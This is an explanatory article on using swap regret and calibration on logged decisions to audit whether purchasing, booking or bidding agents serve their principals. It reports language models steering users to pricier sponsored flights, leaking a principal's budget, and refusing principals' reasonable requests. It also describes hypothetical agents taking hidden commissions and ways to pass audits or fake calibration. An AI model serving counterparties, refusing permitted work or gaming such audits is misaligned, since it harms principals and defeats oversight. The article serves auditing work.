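# Using regret tests on logged decisions to audit whether an agent serves its principal

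## What is a regret test, and what can it say about an agent's loyalty?

A regret test checks a long run of past decisions by comparing their payoff with what some simple change would have brought, such as using one supplier throughout or using supplier B wherever the record shows supplier C. Regret is the average gain per decision that the best such change would have yielded. Computer scientists and economists first used the measure to study algorithms that learn from experience, and later turned it into an audit for collusion between pricing programs. The same calculation works for a program that buys, books or bids on someone's behalf, where it provides evidence of how well the program has served that person.

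The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the program decides. The *agent* is the program, though a human buyer or broker would also fit the definition. The *assigned objective* is the measure of payoff the agent must maximise for the principal, such as money saved or goods delivered on time. The *log* records what the agent chose, what resulted from each choice and, in better logs, how likely the agent was to choose each option.

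Recent work on language-model agents, which carry out tasks using the kind of model that powers a chatbot, adds another role, that of the seller, landlord or employer who deals with the agent and may want something the principal does not. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this party the opponent, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls it the counterparty.

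An agent's choices can benefit its counterparties and the companies that build and run it. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that a consumer may never see the options an agent passed over. A choice that earns the platform a commission and costs the consumer a higher fee can therefore go unnoticed. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 language models to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other, and the company's standing instructions suggested but did not require that the model favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

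A traveller who receives one such recommendation has little evidence for judging the agent's loyalty, but a firm that books ten thousand flights through the same agent has a log to test. Someone must decide whose payoff counts before computing regret from that log, because the airline's commission partner would be satisfied with the same bookings even if they served the firm poorly.

### External regret and swap regret

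Suppose the log holds $T$ decisions. In decision $t$, the agent chose option $a_t$, and option $b$ would have given the principal a payoff of $u_t(b)$.

External regret is the average payoff per decision that the best single fixed option would have added:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{b}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(b)-u_t(a_t)\bigr]$$

Swap regret is the average payoff per decision that the best replacement rule would have added. A replacement rule, written $\sigma$, has the form "whenever you chose X, choose Y instead", with one Y for each X:

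$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_t(\sigma(a_t))-u_t(a_t)\bigr]$$

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) define both quantities this way for sellers who set prices. They call swap regret "calibrated regret", and other writers call it "internal regret".

Swap regret is never negative, because leaving every choice as it is counts as a replacement rule, and its gain is zero. Swap regret is also never smaller than external regret, because replacing every choice with the same option is a replacement rule too. External regret is negative whenever the agent's mix of choices did better than every fixed option would have.

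With ten options there are ten billion replacement rules, but an auditor doesn't have to check them all. Replacing A with another option doesn't affect the decisions in which the agent chose C, so the auditor can find the best substitute for each option separately and add up the gains. For ten options, this takes at most ninety comparisons.

### A purchasing agent with a commission

A company lets an agent place 100 orders with three suppliers. Half the orders are urgent and half are ordinary, and the agent can tell which is which. Supplier A is fast and expensive, B is slow and cheap, and C is somewhat worse than B on both kinds of order. The company's payoff per order is as follows.

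| | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Ordinary order | 1 | 8 | 6 |

The agent sends the 50 urgent orders to A. It sends the 50 ordinary ones to C, because C pays the agent a commission. The company earns 50 × 10 + 50 × 6 = 800.

To calculate external regret, the auditor works out what each supplier would have brought on all 100 orders. A would have brought 500 + 50 = 550, B 200 + 400 = 600, and C 100 + 300 = 400. B is the best single supplier, but its total is 200 less than the agent's 800. External regret is therefore (600 − 800) / 100, or minus 2 per order, and the agent looks excellent on this measure.

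To compute swap regret, the auditor tries substitutes for each of the two suppliers the agent used. Moving the A orders to B would lose 300, and moving them to C would lose 400. Moving the C orders to A would lose 250, but moving them to B would gain 2 on each of the 50 orders, or 100 in total. The best replacement rule therefore keeps A and replaces C with B, so swap regret is 100 over 100 orders, or 1 per order.

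External regret missed the loss because the agent gained more by spotting urgent orders than it lost. This kind of offsetting is the main reason to prefer swap regret as the standard. The auditor also didn't need to know which orders were urgent to find the loss, because the agent had already separated them by sending one kind to A and the other to C. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field, explains that an agent that chooses differently on different occasions reveals that it knows something about them, and that low swap regret means it has made full use of what it revealed.

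The table in the example includes the payoff B would have given on orders that went to C, but a real log records only the outcome of the option the agent took. The auditor must estimate the other payoffs from occasions when the agent chose differently. In practice, this would be a serious obstacle here because the agent never used B.

### What the auditor can leave unopened

The test is "black-box" because its calculation doesn't use the agent's code, the weights of its neural network, or any reasoning it wrote down. Hartline and colleagues chose this approach after considering two "inside the head" methods that the economist Joseph Harrington had discussed for pricing programs. In the first, a regulator reads the source code, but this requires expensive experts and may expose trade secrets, and the code of a deep neural network reveals little about its behaviour. In the second, a regulator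 feeds the program invented inputs and watches what it does, but there are far too many possible inputs to cover, and the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed that software can behave well under inspection and badly on the road. A log records what the agent did in real use rather than in an inspection, although an agent that knows of the audit may still adapt to it.

Most existing tests of loyalty in language-model agents use staged situations. Li and Shi built 75 conversations in which a simulated counterparty tries to extract secrets or concessions, and two other models judge how the agent did. Staging lets a researcher choose the temptation and repeat it exactly, but it doesn't show whether the agent behaves the same way in real work.

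*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) instead uses a method closer to a controlled experiment. A simulated traveller considers the same travel package twice, once after a sales message from a model with information about commissions and once after a bare factual description. Over 143 such pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points with one model playing the traveller and by 3.50 points with another. Because everything else stays fixed, an auditor can attribute the increase to the message, which no regret test allows. However, the auditor must be able to run the agent at will, and the travellers are simulated. A regret test uses decisions the agent has already made and measures the principal's loss, whatever its cause.

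Even in a black-box audit, the operator has to keep a proper log, including the probabilities, and the auditor has to trust it. Hartline and colleagues assume that the program drew each price from the probabilities it recorded, and suggest that cryptography can assure the regulator of this. The auditor must also be able to score each outcome numerically against the assigned objective, which is easy for purchase prices but may be the hardest part of auditing an agent that screens job applicants.

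### From learning algorithms to pricing audits

Regret comes from the study of online learning, where a program makes repeated choices without knowing their payoffs in advance. Hartline credits a 1957 paper by James Hannan with the idea that low regret is easy to achieve. Suppose a learner has three options with payoffs between 0 and 1, plays 10,000 rounds, and sees every option's payoff after each round. One standard later algorithm guarantees expected external regret of at most about 0.02 per round, even if an adversary fixed the payoffs beforehand to do as much damage as possible.

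Swap regret comes from game theory. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000, showed that simple learning procedures lead repeated play towards a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and no player can gain by disobeying. Players have no swap regret exactly when the record of their play forms such an equilibrium. In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret, by running one copy of it for each option. In the case above, their method guarantees swap regret of at most about 0.06 per round. These results help show that an audit is fair, because an agent can meet the standard whatever the other parties do.

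Designers had previously used regret to make guarantees about their own algorithms. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used it to draw conclusions about agents they had not designed. They wanted to estimate how much a click was worth to each advertiser bidding for space beside search results. Earlier methods assumed that all bidders had reached equilibrium. Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that each bidder had low external regret, and worked out which values per click would make the observed bids consistent with that assumption.

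In a study of data from Microsoft's ad auctions, advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their value. Some of each advertiser's listings showed almost no regret, but most had regret spread well away from zero, which was interpreted as a sign that the bidders were still learning. An auditor should consider the same explanation, because an agent that is new to its job will also show regret, even if nobody has bribed it.

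Hartline and colleagues then turned the method into an audit. They describe collusion as an agreement, possibly unspoken, to keep prices higher than would be most profitable for each seller given what the others charge. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. A seller who keeps to the collusive price gives up profit it could have made by undercutting, and that lost profit appears in its log as swap regret.

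The regulator does not know the seller's costs, so it tries every cost in a plausible range and judges the seller by the one that gives the lowest regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) later based the test on the highest regret consistent with the data, which relaxed some of the test's assumptions about how widely a seller must experiment.

### Whose payoff, and whose protection

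The pricing audit protects the public from a seller, but the payoff in its formula is the seller's own profit, and buyers do not appear in it. A seller passes by competently pursuing its own profit, one sale at a time. A loyalty audit uses the principal's payoff instead, because its purpose is to protect the principal from the agent.

This makes one part of the audit easier, because a principal can often write down the assigned objective and hold the agent to it, while a regulator has to guess at a seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues describe a similar case in a footnote about the pricing tools that platforms such as Airbnb offer to sellers. If sellers report their costs to the tool, a regulator could require prices that are competitive at those costs, which leaves much less room to excuse other prices.

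Auditing for loyalty is also harder because the agent may gain from behaviour that fails the test. Hartline and colleagues call a program's failure to optimise a "mistake", which is a natural view for a seller, since it loses its own profit. The purchasing agent lost 100 points that belonged to someone else. If it valued C's commission at between 2 and 8 points an order, it made the best choices by its own values, because C would beat B on ordinary orders but A would still beat C on urgent ones. Unlike an honest seller, which gives up nothing by passing the pricing audit, this agent would have to give up its commission to pass, so it has a reason to look for a way round the test.

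### Good decisions, competence and aim

People who call an agent "loyal" often conflate three claims: that its decisions were good for the principal, that it is competent, and that it aims at the principal's good. Almost any combination of these claims can be true, and regret measures only the quality of the decisions.

A regret test measures quality only against a limited set of alternatives. Suppose a lazier purchasing agent ignores urgency and sends all 100 orders to B. The company earns 600. Moving everything to A would lose 50 and moving everything to C would lose 200, so external regret and swap regret are both zero. The lazy agent passes, while the commission-taker fails despite having earned the company 800. The lazy agent's orders revealed no knowledge of urgency, so the test could not compare them with choices that used that knowledge. Zero swap regret shows that no simple replacement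 would have helped, but it does not show that the principal got the best available service.

An agent's competence and aim are easy to confuse. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the law separates them. A fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to act for another, such as a trustee) breaches the duty of loyalty by taking an undisclosed commission, and the duty of care by being less diligent than a competent peer would be. A purchasing agent that took no commission but had an out-of-date price list for C could log exactly the same orders as the corrupt one, so its swap regret would also be 1.

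Experiments with language models give the distinction some support. Li and Shi found that three of 13 models failed their principals in more than half of the test runs. These models failed mostly by refusing the principal's own reasonable requests, which hurt the principal without helping the other side, and they hardly ever leaked a secret. Huang and colleagues found that general capability does not guarantee loyalty. GPT-5.5, for instance, disclosed a tenant's budget and lease constraints while negotiating the rent. This is decent evidence that skill at other tasks does not carry over to guarding a principal's interests, but weaker evidence about aims, because a model that gives away a budget may just be a poor negotiator.

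An agent can also serve its principal well for the wrong reason. If B, rather than C, pays the commission, the agent sends urgent orders to A and ordinary ones to B. The company then earns 900, the most it could have earned, so swap regret is zero. But if the agent doesn't disclose the commission, it has still breached the duty of loyalty as Greenwood describes it.

If an agent has given its principal the best possible service, its motives seem not to matter for orders already placed. Greenwood goes some way towards setting motives aside altogether, defining loyalty through observable conduct under a written contract so that nobody has to settle what the agent wants. But principals mostly audit an agent to decide whether to keep using it, and its motives can affect what it does next. If C outbids B for the agent's favour next month, a loyal agent will keep ordering from B and a disloyal one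 will not, even though their logs are identical up to that day.

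## Why test for swaps rather than against the best single option?

External regret is easier to explain than swap regret, and much of the research on learning algorithms tries to keep it low. But a test of external regret can miss bad behavior in settings quite different from that of the corrupt purchasing agent. A seller that charges a collusive price can pass the test because its knowledge of its customers makes up for the price. Even where nobody has private knowledge, an outsider can lead a learning program into poor choices while the program's external regret stays at zero.

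### A collusive price offset by a discount

Hartline and colleagues return to their two-seller market, where the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Seller 2 charges 0.66 throughout. Seller 1 can recognise the quarter of buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, so it never undercuts seller 2 on a customer seller 2 could win.

The table shows seller 1's profit per buyer, averaged over all buyers, at these prices and at some alternatives.

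| Seller 1's prices | From low-value buyers | From everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66 (what it charged) | 0.0200 | 0.1580 | 0.1780 |
| 0.52 for all (best single price) | 0 | 0.1773 | 0.1773 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.0200 | 0.1711 | 0.1911 |
| 0.30 and 0.52 | 0.0200 | 0.1773 | 0.1973 |

The best single price would have earned slightly less than seller 1 did, so external regret is about −0.0007 and seller 1 passes. Seller 1 lost 0.0193 per buyer by charging most buyers 0.66 instead of 0.52, but its discount brought in 0.0200 that it would not have earned at the best single price.

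Swap regret treats the two prices separately. Keeping 0.30 and replacing 0.66 with 0.60, the swap Hartline and colleagues point to, adds 0.013 per buyer to seller 1's profit. Replacing 0.66 with 0.52 instead adds 0.019, or 11%.

Seller 1 passes by a very thin margin and would have failed with somewhat fewer low-value buyers. But the gains from private knowledge hide the loss, as they did for the purchasing agent, and a better-informed agent can hide a larger loss. The rival, seller 2, earns about 0.022 more per buyer than it would if seller 1 charged 0.52. If seller 1 had left its pricing to an agent that secretly worked for seller 2, a test of external regret would not have caught the agent.

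### Steering a learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study games in which nobody has private knowledge. A learner, which bases its choices on past results, plays many rounds against a leader, who knows how the learner works and plans ahead. In one game, the leader picks Up or Down each round while the learner picks Left, Mid or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the learner's second, and 0.01 stands for any small positive number.

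| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would most like to play Down while the learner plays Right. But a learner that expected Down would choose Mid, and the leader would lose 2.

The usual yardstick for the leader is the *Stackelberg value*. This is the most it can earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of moves and keeping to it, when the other player responds in its own best interest. In this game the Stackelberg value is 0:

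- If the leader plays Up less than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader gets −2.
- If the leader plays Up between half and about 99% of the time, the best response is Right. The leader then averages 2 − 4*p*, where *p* is the share of Up, and this is never more than 0.
- If the leader plays Up more often than that, the best response is Left, and the leader gets 0.

Deng and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any learner with low external regret by playing a suitable fixed mix. The leader can do even better against a *mean-based* learner, which hardly ever picks an option whose total payoff so far is well below the best total. Several popular algorithms with low external regret are mean-based.

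To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner always picks the option that would have earned the most so far. The leader plays Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000. The table shows what each option would have earned by each stage.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5,000 rounds of Up | 50 | −5,000 | 0 |
| After 50 rounds of Down | 0 | −4,950 | 0 |
| After 5,000 rounds of Down | −4,950 | 0 | 0 |

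In the first half, Left builds a small lead, and the learner stays with it. When the leader switches to Down, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Mid is the best choice in every remaining round, but its total is still 4,950 below zero because of the first half. The learner therefore moves to Right and stays there. Mid's total catches up only as the game ends.

The leader earns 2 in each of the last 4,950 rounds, which comes to 0.99 per round over the whole game. The learner earns nothing overall. Playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned nothing, and playing Left throughout would have lost 4,950, so the learner's external regret is exactly zero. But replacing Right with Mid would have added 1 in each of those 4,950 rounds, so swap regret is 0.495 per round. (This calculation takes the leader's moves as given. A leader who met Mid would soon have stopped playing Down.)

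Real mean-based algorithms shift from one option to another gradually, so the leader loses a little payoff at each switch. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader still earns about 1 per round, and that the same plan works against every mean-based algorithm. To use it, the leader must know the payoffs and how long the game will last.

Finding the best possible plan is much harder. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan against a mean-based learner that earns within a small fixed amount per round of the best plan. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, so this result probably limits leaders in large games with many options. It gives the learner little protection in small games, where a leader can profit from a two-step plan.

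### How low swap regret prevents steering

The learner went wrong because it judged Mid by rounds in which the leader had been playing differently. Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each option it uses. When it moves from Left to Right, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays Right. The leader plays Down in all of those rounds, so Mid looks better than Right almost at once. The learner moves to Mid, and the leader gets −2 instead of 2.

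Deng and colleagues prove that the same protection holds in every game of this type. If the learner's swap regret shrinks towards zero, the leader's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value.

The proof handles each of the learner's options separately. In the rounds where the learner chose Right, the leader played Up and Down in some proportion. If the learner has no swap regret, Right was a best response to that mix. The leader could therefore have announced the mix in advance and gotten the same response, so the leader's average payoff in those rounds is at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true for Left and Mid, so the bound holds for the whole game.

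Hartline gives a version for a learner that has some swap regret left. With $V$ for the Stackelberg value and $C$ for a constant that depends on the game,

$$\text{leader's average payoff} \;\le\; V + C\cdot R_{\text{swap}}$$

This argument uses only the record of play, so it applies to logs from any kind of program. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) adds that low swap regret is also, in a precise sense, necessary for this protection, so an auditor could not replace it with a much weaker condition.

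But the constant $C$ can be very large. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 when it plays Up and the follower plays Left, and nothing otherwise. The follower earns a small amount, say 0.01, when it answers Up with Right, and nothing otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because any chance of Up makes Right the better response. If the leader always plays Up and the follower always plays Left, the follower's swap regret is only 0.01 per round, but the leader earns 1 per round. An audit that tolerated regret of 0.01 would pass this follower. Its principal would have lost very little, but the outsider would have gained a hundred times as much and could afford to pay the follower well for playing Left.

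*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends the theorem to contracts and to persuasion, where a better-informed party decides what to reveal. In the paper, the "principal" is the party doing the steering and the "agent" is the learner. Lin and Chen find that the steering party's gain over the Stackelberg value is at most proportional to the learner's average swap regret. This holds even if the steering party has private information, such as a seller's knowledge of the quality of its own goods.

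The theorem fails when the learner has private information. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on such games, in which a leader can sometimes earn much more than the Stackelberg value even from a learner without swap regret. Hartline notes that these games need a more sophisticated version of swap regret. This gap matters for loyalty audits because an agent usually knows things its counterparty doesn't, such as the principal's budget. The theorem also covers only two players, although *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) considers one leader facing several learners.

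### What happens when everyone passes

When no player has swap regret, the record of their play forms a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by disobeying the mediator.

Suppose a mediator picks one round at random from the log and privately tells each player what it did in that round. A player who hears "B" learns only that it chose B in that round. It would gain by choosing A instead exactly when replacing B with A would have raised its average payoff over all the rounds in which it chose B, and swap regret measures this gain.

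If the players have only low external regret, the result is a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, in which each player must decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose heavily when they tie. Suppose one player shows scissors and the other paper, and they exchange moves every round. Each wins half the time and averages zero, and neither would have done better by playing the same move every round. But a player who hears "paper" can infer that the other has scissors, so replacing paper with rock would turn every loss into a win.

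*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* gives an example of behavior that can pass a test of external regret in a market where neither seller has private information. Both sellers have zero costs and can charge 1, 2 or 3. In their most profitable correlated equilibrium, both charge 2. Seller 2 uses a mean-based algorithm, and seller 1 steers it by charging 1 for a long first phase and then 3 for a second phase that is 10% longer. Seller 2 soon matches the price in each phase.

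The steering works for much the same reason as before. In the second phase, seller 2 would earn more by undercutting at 2 than by matching at 3. But in the first phase, a price of 2 would have earned it less than either alternative, and the second phase ends just before 2 can make up the difference. The table gives average amounts per round for a long game.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
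| Profit in the best correlated equilibrium | 1.230 | 0.770 |
| Profit with steering | 1.259 | 0.788 |
| External regret with steering | 0 | 0 |
| Swap regret with steering | 0.074 | 0.039 |

Both sellers earn about 2.4% more than in any correlated equilibrium, at the expense of buyers, whose average price rises from 2 to about 2.05. The effect is small and the market is invented, so this example is little evidence of how much harm steering does in practice. But it proves that two sellers can both pass an external regret test while earning more than competition would allow. They could not both pass a strict swap regret test, because their play would then be a correlated equilibrium and they would earn less.

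### Meeting the stricter standard

An agent can keep its swap regret low with Blum and Mansour's method, which runs a separate copy of a low-external-regret algorithm for each option.

Suppose an agent chooses between suppliers A and B. Copy A is responsible for the rounds in which the agent chooses A, and copy B for the rounds in which it chooses B. In each round, both copies propose probabilities for choosing each supplier. For example, copy A might propose 90% for A and 10% for B, while copy B proposes 30% for A and 70% for B.

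The method then requires a mix that reproduces itself. If the agent picks a copy according to the mix and follows that copy's proposal, its overall chance of choosing each supplier must match the mix. Here the mix is 75% for A and 25% for B, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The agent draws its supplier from this mix. Copy A then learns from 75% of each supplier's payoff, and copy B from the other 25%.

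The chance of consulting copy A is now the same as the chance of choosing supplier A, so copy A's record represents the rounds in which the agent chose A. Because copy A has low external regret, no single supplier would have done much better in those rounds. The same is true of copy B, so no replacement rule would have gained much overall.

With $k$ options, swap regret is at most $k$ times the external regret of one copy. For ten options, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.30 per round, and a refinement that Hartline describes lowers it to about 0.10. Both bounds assume that the agent sees the payoff every option would have given. Hartline notes that the method can be adapted for agents that see only the result of their own choice, as most purchasing agents do.

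Budgets are a more serious difficulty. An agent with a fixed budget must decide whether to spend now or save for later, and may learn too late that it chose wrongly. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* explains that a learner with a budget can't guarantee that even its external regret will vanish against every possible sequence of events. It can guarantee this only under milder conditions, such as when the counterparty's behaviour doesn't change. An auditor should therefore be careful about holding a purchasing agent with a quarterly budget to a standard designed for separate decisions.

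### Which test a principal needs

The leader in these games could be a supplier, a platform or anyone else who deals with the agent repeatedly. For example, a purchasing agent might compare a wholesaler's spot prices with its standing contract by their average cost since the agent began work. The wholesaler keeps spot prices high for six months, until the agent settles on the contract, and then lets them fall well below the contract price. The agent keeps using the contract because the earlier high prices still raise the spot average. Nobody has bribed the agent, and its external regret may be close to zero, but the principal is overpaying on every order. If the wholesaler's other customers use the same agent, the wholesaler can learn how it responds and use the same tactic again.

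A test of swap regret would reveal the overpayment, but a principal is in a weaker position than a market regulator because it can usually audit only its own agent. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* discusses a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one seller leads a second seller, which has no swap regret, to charge high prices. The regulator can still catch the first seller, because that seller fails the audit. A principal whose agent passes usually can't audit the outsider the agent deals with, and an outsider with a strong bargaining position can still collect its Stackelberg value.

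The simpler test is sometimes enough. Deng and colleagues show that low external regret prevents a leader from getting more than its Stackelberg value when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as when two parties divide a fixed sum. Most commercial dealings are not like this, because delivery dates, quality and commissions can matter more to one side than to the other.

External regret is also enough when an agent can only approve or reject. Always approving would change only the agent's rejections, and always rejecting would change only its approvals, so comparing the agent with these two fixed policies already tests both possible swaps. With two options, an agent with no external regret therefore has no swap regret, and when external regret is positive, swap regret is at most twice as large.

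## Is a well-calibrated agent a loyal one?

Blum and Mansour's method keeps swap regret low without predicting anything. An agent can also keep it low by forecasting what will happen and choosing the option that looks best for its principal. For this to work, the forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that events given probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time.

Suppose an agent sends 100 shipments for a company, each by air or by sea. A shipment by air earns the company 6 points whatever happens. A shipment by sea earns 10 if the port is clear and nothing if it is congested. Before each shipment, the agent writes down the probability that the port will be clear, and the port authority later publishes whether it was.

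| Forecast that the port will be clear | Shipments | Port was clear | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 20% | 30 | 6 | 20% |

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Real ones never are, so researchers score how far forecasts are from the observed shares. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) averages the gaps between each forecast and the observed share, weighting each gap by how often the forecaster used that forecast. If the port had been clear for only 15 of the 30 shipments in the second row, that row's gap would be 20 percentage points and the score would be 6.

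The expected payoff from sea is ten times the forecast probability, so an agent acting for the company should choose sea whenever the forecast is above 60%. Such an agent sends 70 shipments by sea and 30 by air, and the company earns 570 + 180 = 750.

### From good forecasts to low swap regret

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), Foster and Vohra studied players who forecast each other's moves and choose the best response to each forecast. They proved that if the forecasts are calibrated, no player can gain in the long run by replacing one option with another.

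Every shipment that went by sea had a forecast above 60%, so their average forecast was above 60% too. Because the forecasts were calibrated, the port was clear for the same share of these shipments, 57 out of 70. Sea was therefore the better choice for them as a group, and replacing it with air would have lost 150 points. By the same reasoning, replacing air with sea would have lost 120 points, so swap regret is zero.

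Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, extend the argument to imperfect forecasts. (In their paper, the "principal" is the party whose moves the agent forecasts.) Take all the decisions in which the agent chose option $i$. Let $\bar p_i$ be the average forecast in those decisions and $\bar h_i$ the average of what actually happened. The average gain from replacing $i$ with $j$ has two parts:

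$$u(j,\bar h_i)-u(i,\bar h_i)=\underbrace{u(j,\bar p_i)-u(i,\bar p_i)}_{\text{gain expected from the forecasts}}+\underbrace{\bigl[u(j,\bar h_i)-u(j,\bar p_i)\bigr]+\bigl[u(i,\bar p_i)-u(i,\bar h_i)\bigr]}_{\text{effect of forecast errors}}$$

If the agent always chose the best option according to its forecasts, the first part cannot be positive. The second part is small if the forecasts were right on average. This gives the bound

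$$R_{\text{swap}}\le 2\,U\,m\,k\,e$$

where $U$ is the largest possible payoff, $m$ the number of possible outcomes and $k$ the number of options. The error $e$ is the largest gap between average forecast and average outcome for any option, after multiplying each gap by that option's share of decisions. With an error of 0.01, the bound for the shipping agent is 0.8 points per shipment. A direct calculation from the payoffs gives at most 0.2, so an auditor who knows the payoffs shouldn't rely on the general formula.

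The bound also assumes that the agent has a fixed rule for breaking ties. Without one, calibrated forecasts can still lead to high regret, as Foster and Vohra show with a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match, and loses a point if they differ. Both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, so either choice is a best response. Suppose both then show heads in even rounds and tails in odd rounds. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match and the same player loses every time. That player's swap regret is 2 points per round, the maximum. An agent could favour an outsider in the same way whenever its forecasts make two options equally good, so an auditor should still compute swap regret even when the forecasts and choices look sound.

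### The right forecasts for the wrong person

An agent has low swap regret if its forecasts are calibrated and it uses them to make the choices that are best for its principal. A calibration test checks only the forecasts.

Suppose the airline pays the shipping agent a commission of 5 points for each air shipment, and the agent adds this to the company's payoff when it compares options. Air is now worth 11 to the agent, which is more than sea can ever be worth, so it sends everything by air. The company earns 600 instead of 750. The agent's forecasts are the same as before and still perfectly calibrated.

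An agent can also serve its principal well with badly calibrated forecasts. An agent that announced 100% instead of 90% or 70%, and 0% instead of 20%, would have made the same choices as the loyal agent and earned the same 750 points.

Calibration is also weak evidence of knowledge. The port was clear for 63 of the 100 shipments, so an agent that knew only this base rate could forecast 63% every time and be perfectly calibrated. Like the lazy purchasing agent, it would send everything by sea, on good days and bad, and would earn 630 with no swap regret. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a similar example of an event that happens every second day. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, but it is far less informative than forecasts that alternate correctly between 10% and 90%, which are not calibrated.

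An auditor can make the test stricter by checking calibration separately in winter and summer, or on days that follow congestion. The constant forecast of 63% would fail if the port were usually clear in summer and congested in winter. But the survey also reports a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that, in the long run, a forecaster that knows nothing about the process can pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out.

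### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, start with a simple test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of an event. A forecaster can pass by announcing 100% whenever its past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% whenever they have been too high, and 50% when they are level. The average error then moves towards zero whatever happens next.

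Full calibration is harder to fake because it must hold separately at each forecast level. If a forecaster uses a predictable rule, an adversary can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can avoid this and get as close to perfect calibration as they like, whatever the weather. Hart recalls that many journals immediately rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true".

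Hart's proof uses a game between a forecaster and a rainmaker. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could work out the chance of rain each day and announce it to the nearest 10%, saying 70% when the true chance was between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck would shift the observed frequency by no more than another 5 points, so the calibration error would be at most 10 points.

The forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy, but by John von Neumann's minimax theorem it can still keep its error low against every rainmaker. In a finite game where players may randomise, a player who has a good enough reply to each strategy the other might use also has a single randomised strategy that is good enough against all of them. Keeping the expected error to at most $1/N$ takes $N^3$ days, which is 1,000 days for 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 percentage point.

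Much the same argument works against many other tests. In *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) considered any test that finishes in finite time and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew the process could pass such a test by announcing those probabilities. It follows that a forecaster who knows the test has a randomised strategy that passes whatever the process.

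Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that can collect data indefinitely, as long as they are *future-independent*, meaning that they reject a forecaster based only on events and forecasts up to the time of rejection. An auditor with a log of daily forecasts can run only tests of this kind.

These results weaken a regret audit less than they weaken a test of expertise. If an ignorant forecaster fakes calibration and then chooses what is best for the principal according to those forecasts, the argument for low swap regret still applies (ties aside), because it doesn't depend on how the forecasts became calibrated. The principal is still protected against simple mistakes, but it can't conclude from a good calibration score that the agent knows anything about ports.

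### Tests that are harder to fool

Comparing forecasters with each other gives an auditor more power. Suppose one expert gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%. If they disagree this way many times, the observed frequency can't match both forecasts. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) introduces a "cross-calibration" test, which checks each expert's forecasts separately for every combination of forecasts the group makes. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run. When such an expert takes part, any impostor's strategy will fail for all but a small (in a technical sense) set of possible processes. If nobody in the group is a true expert, the guarantee is weaker, and the paper's stricter test for this case can fail some true experts.

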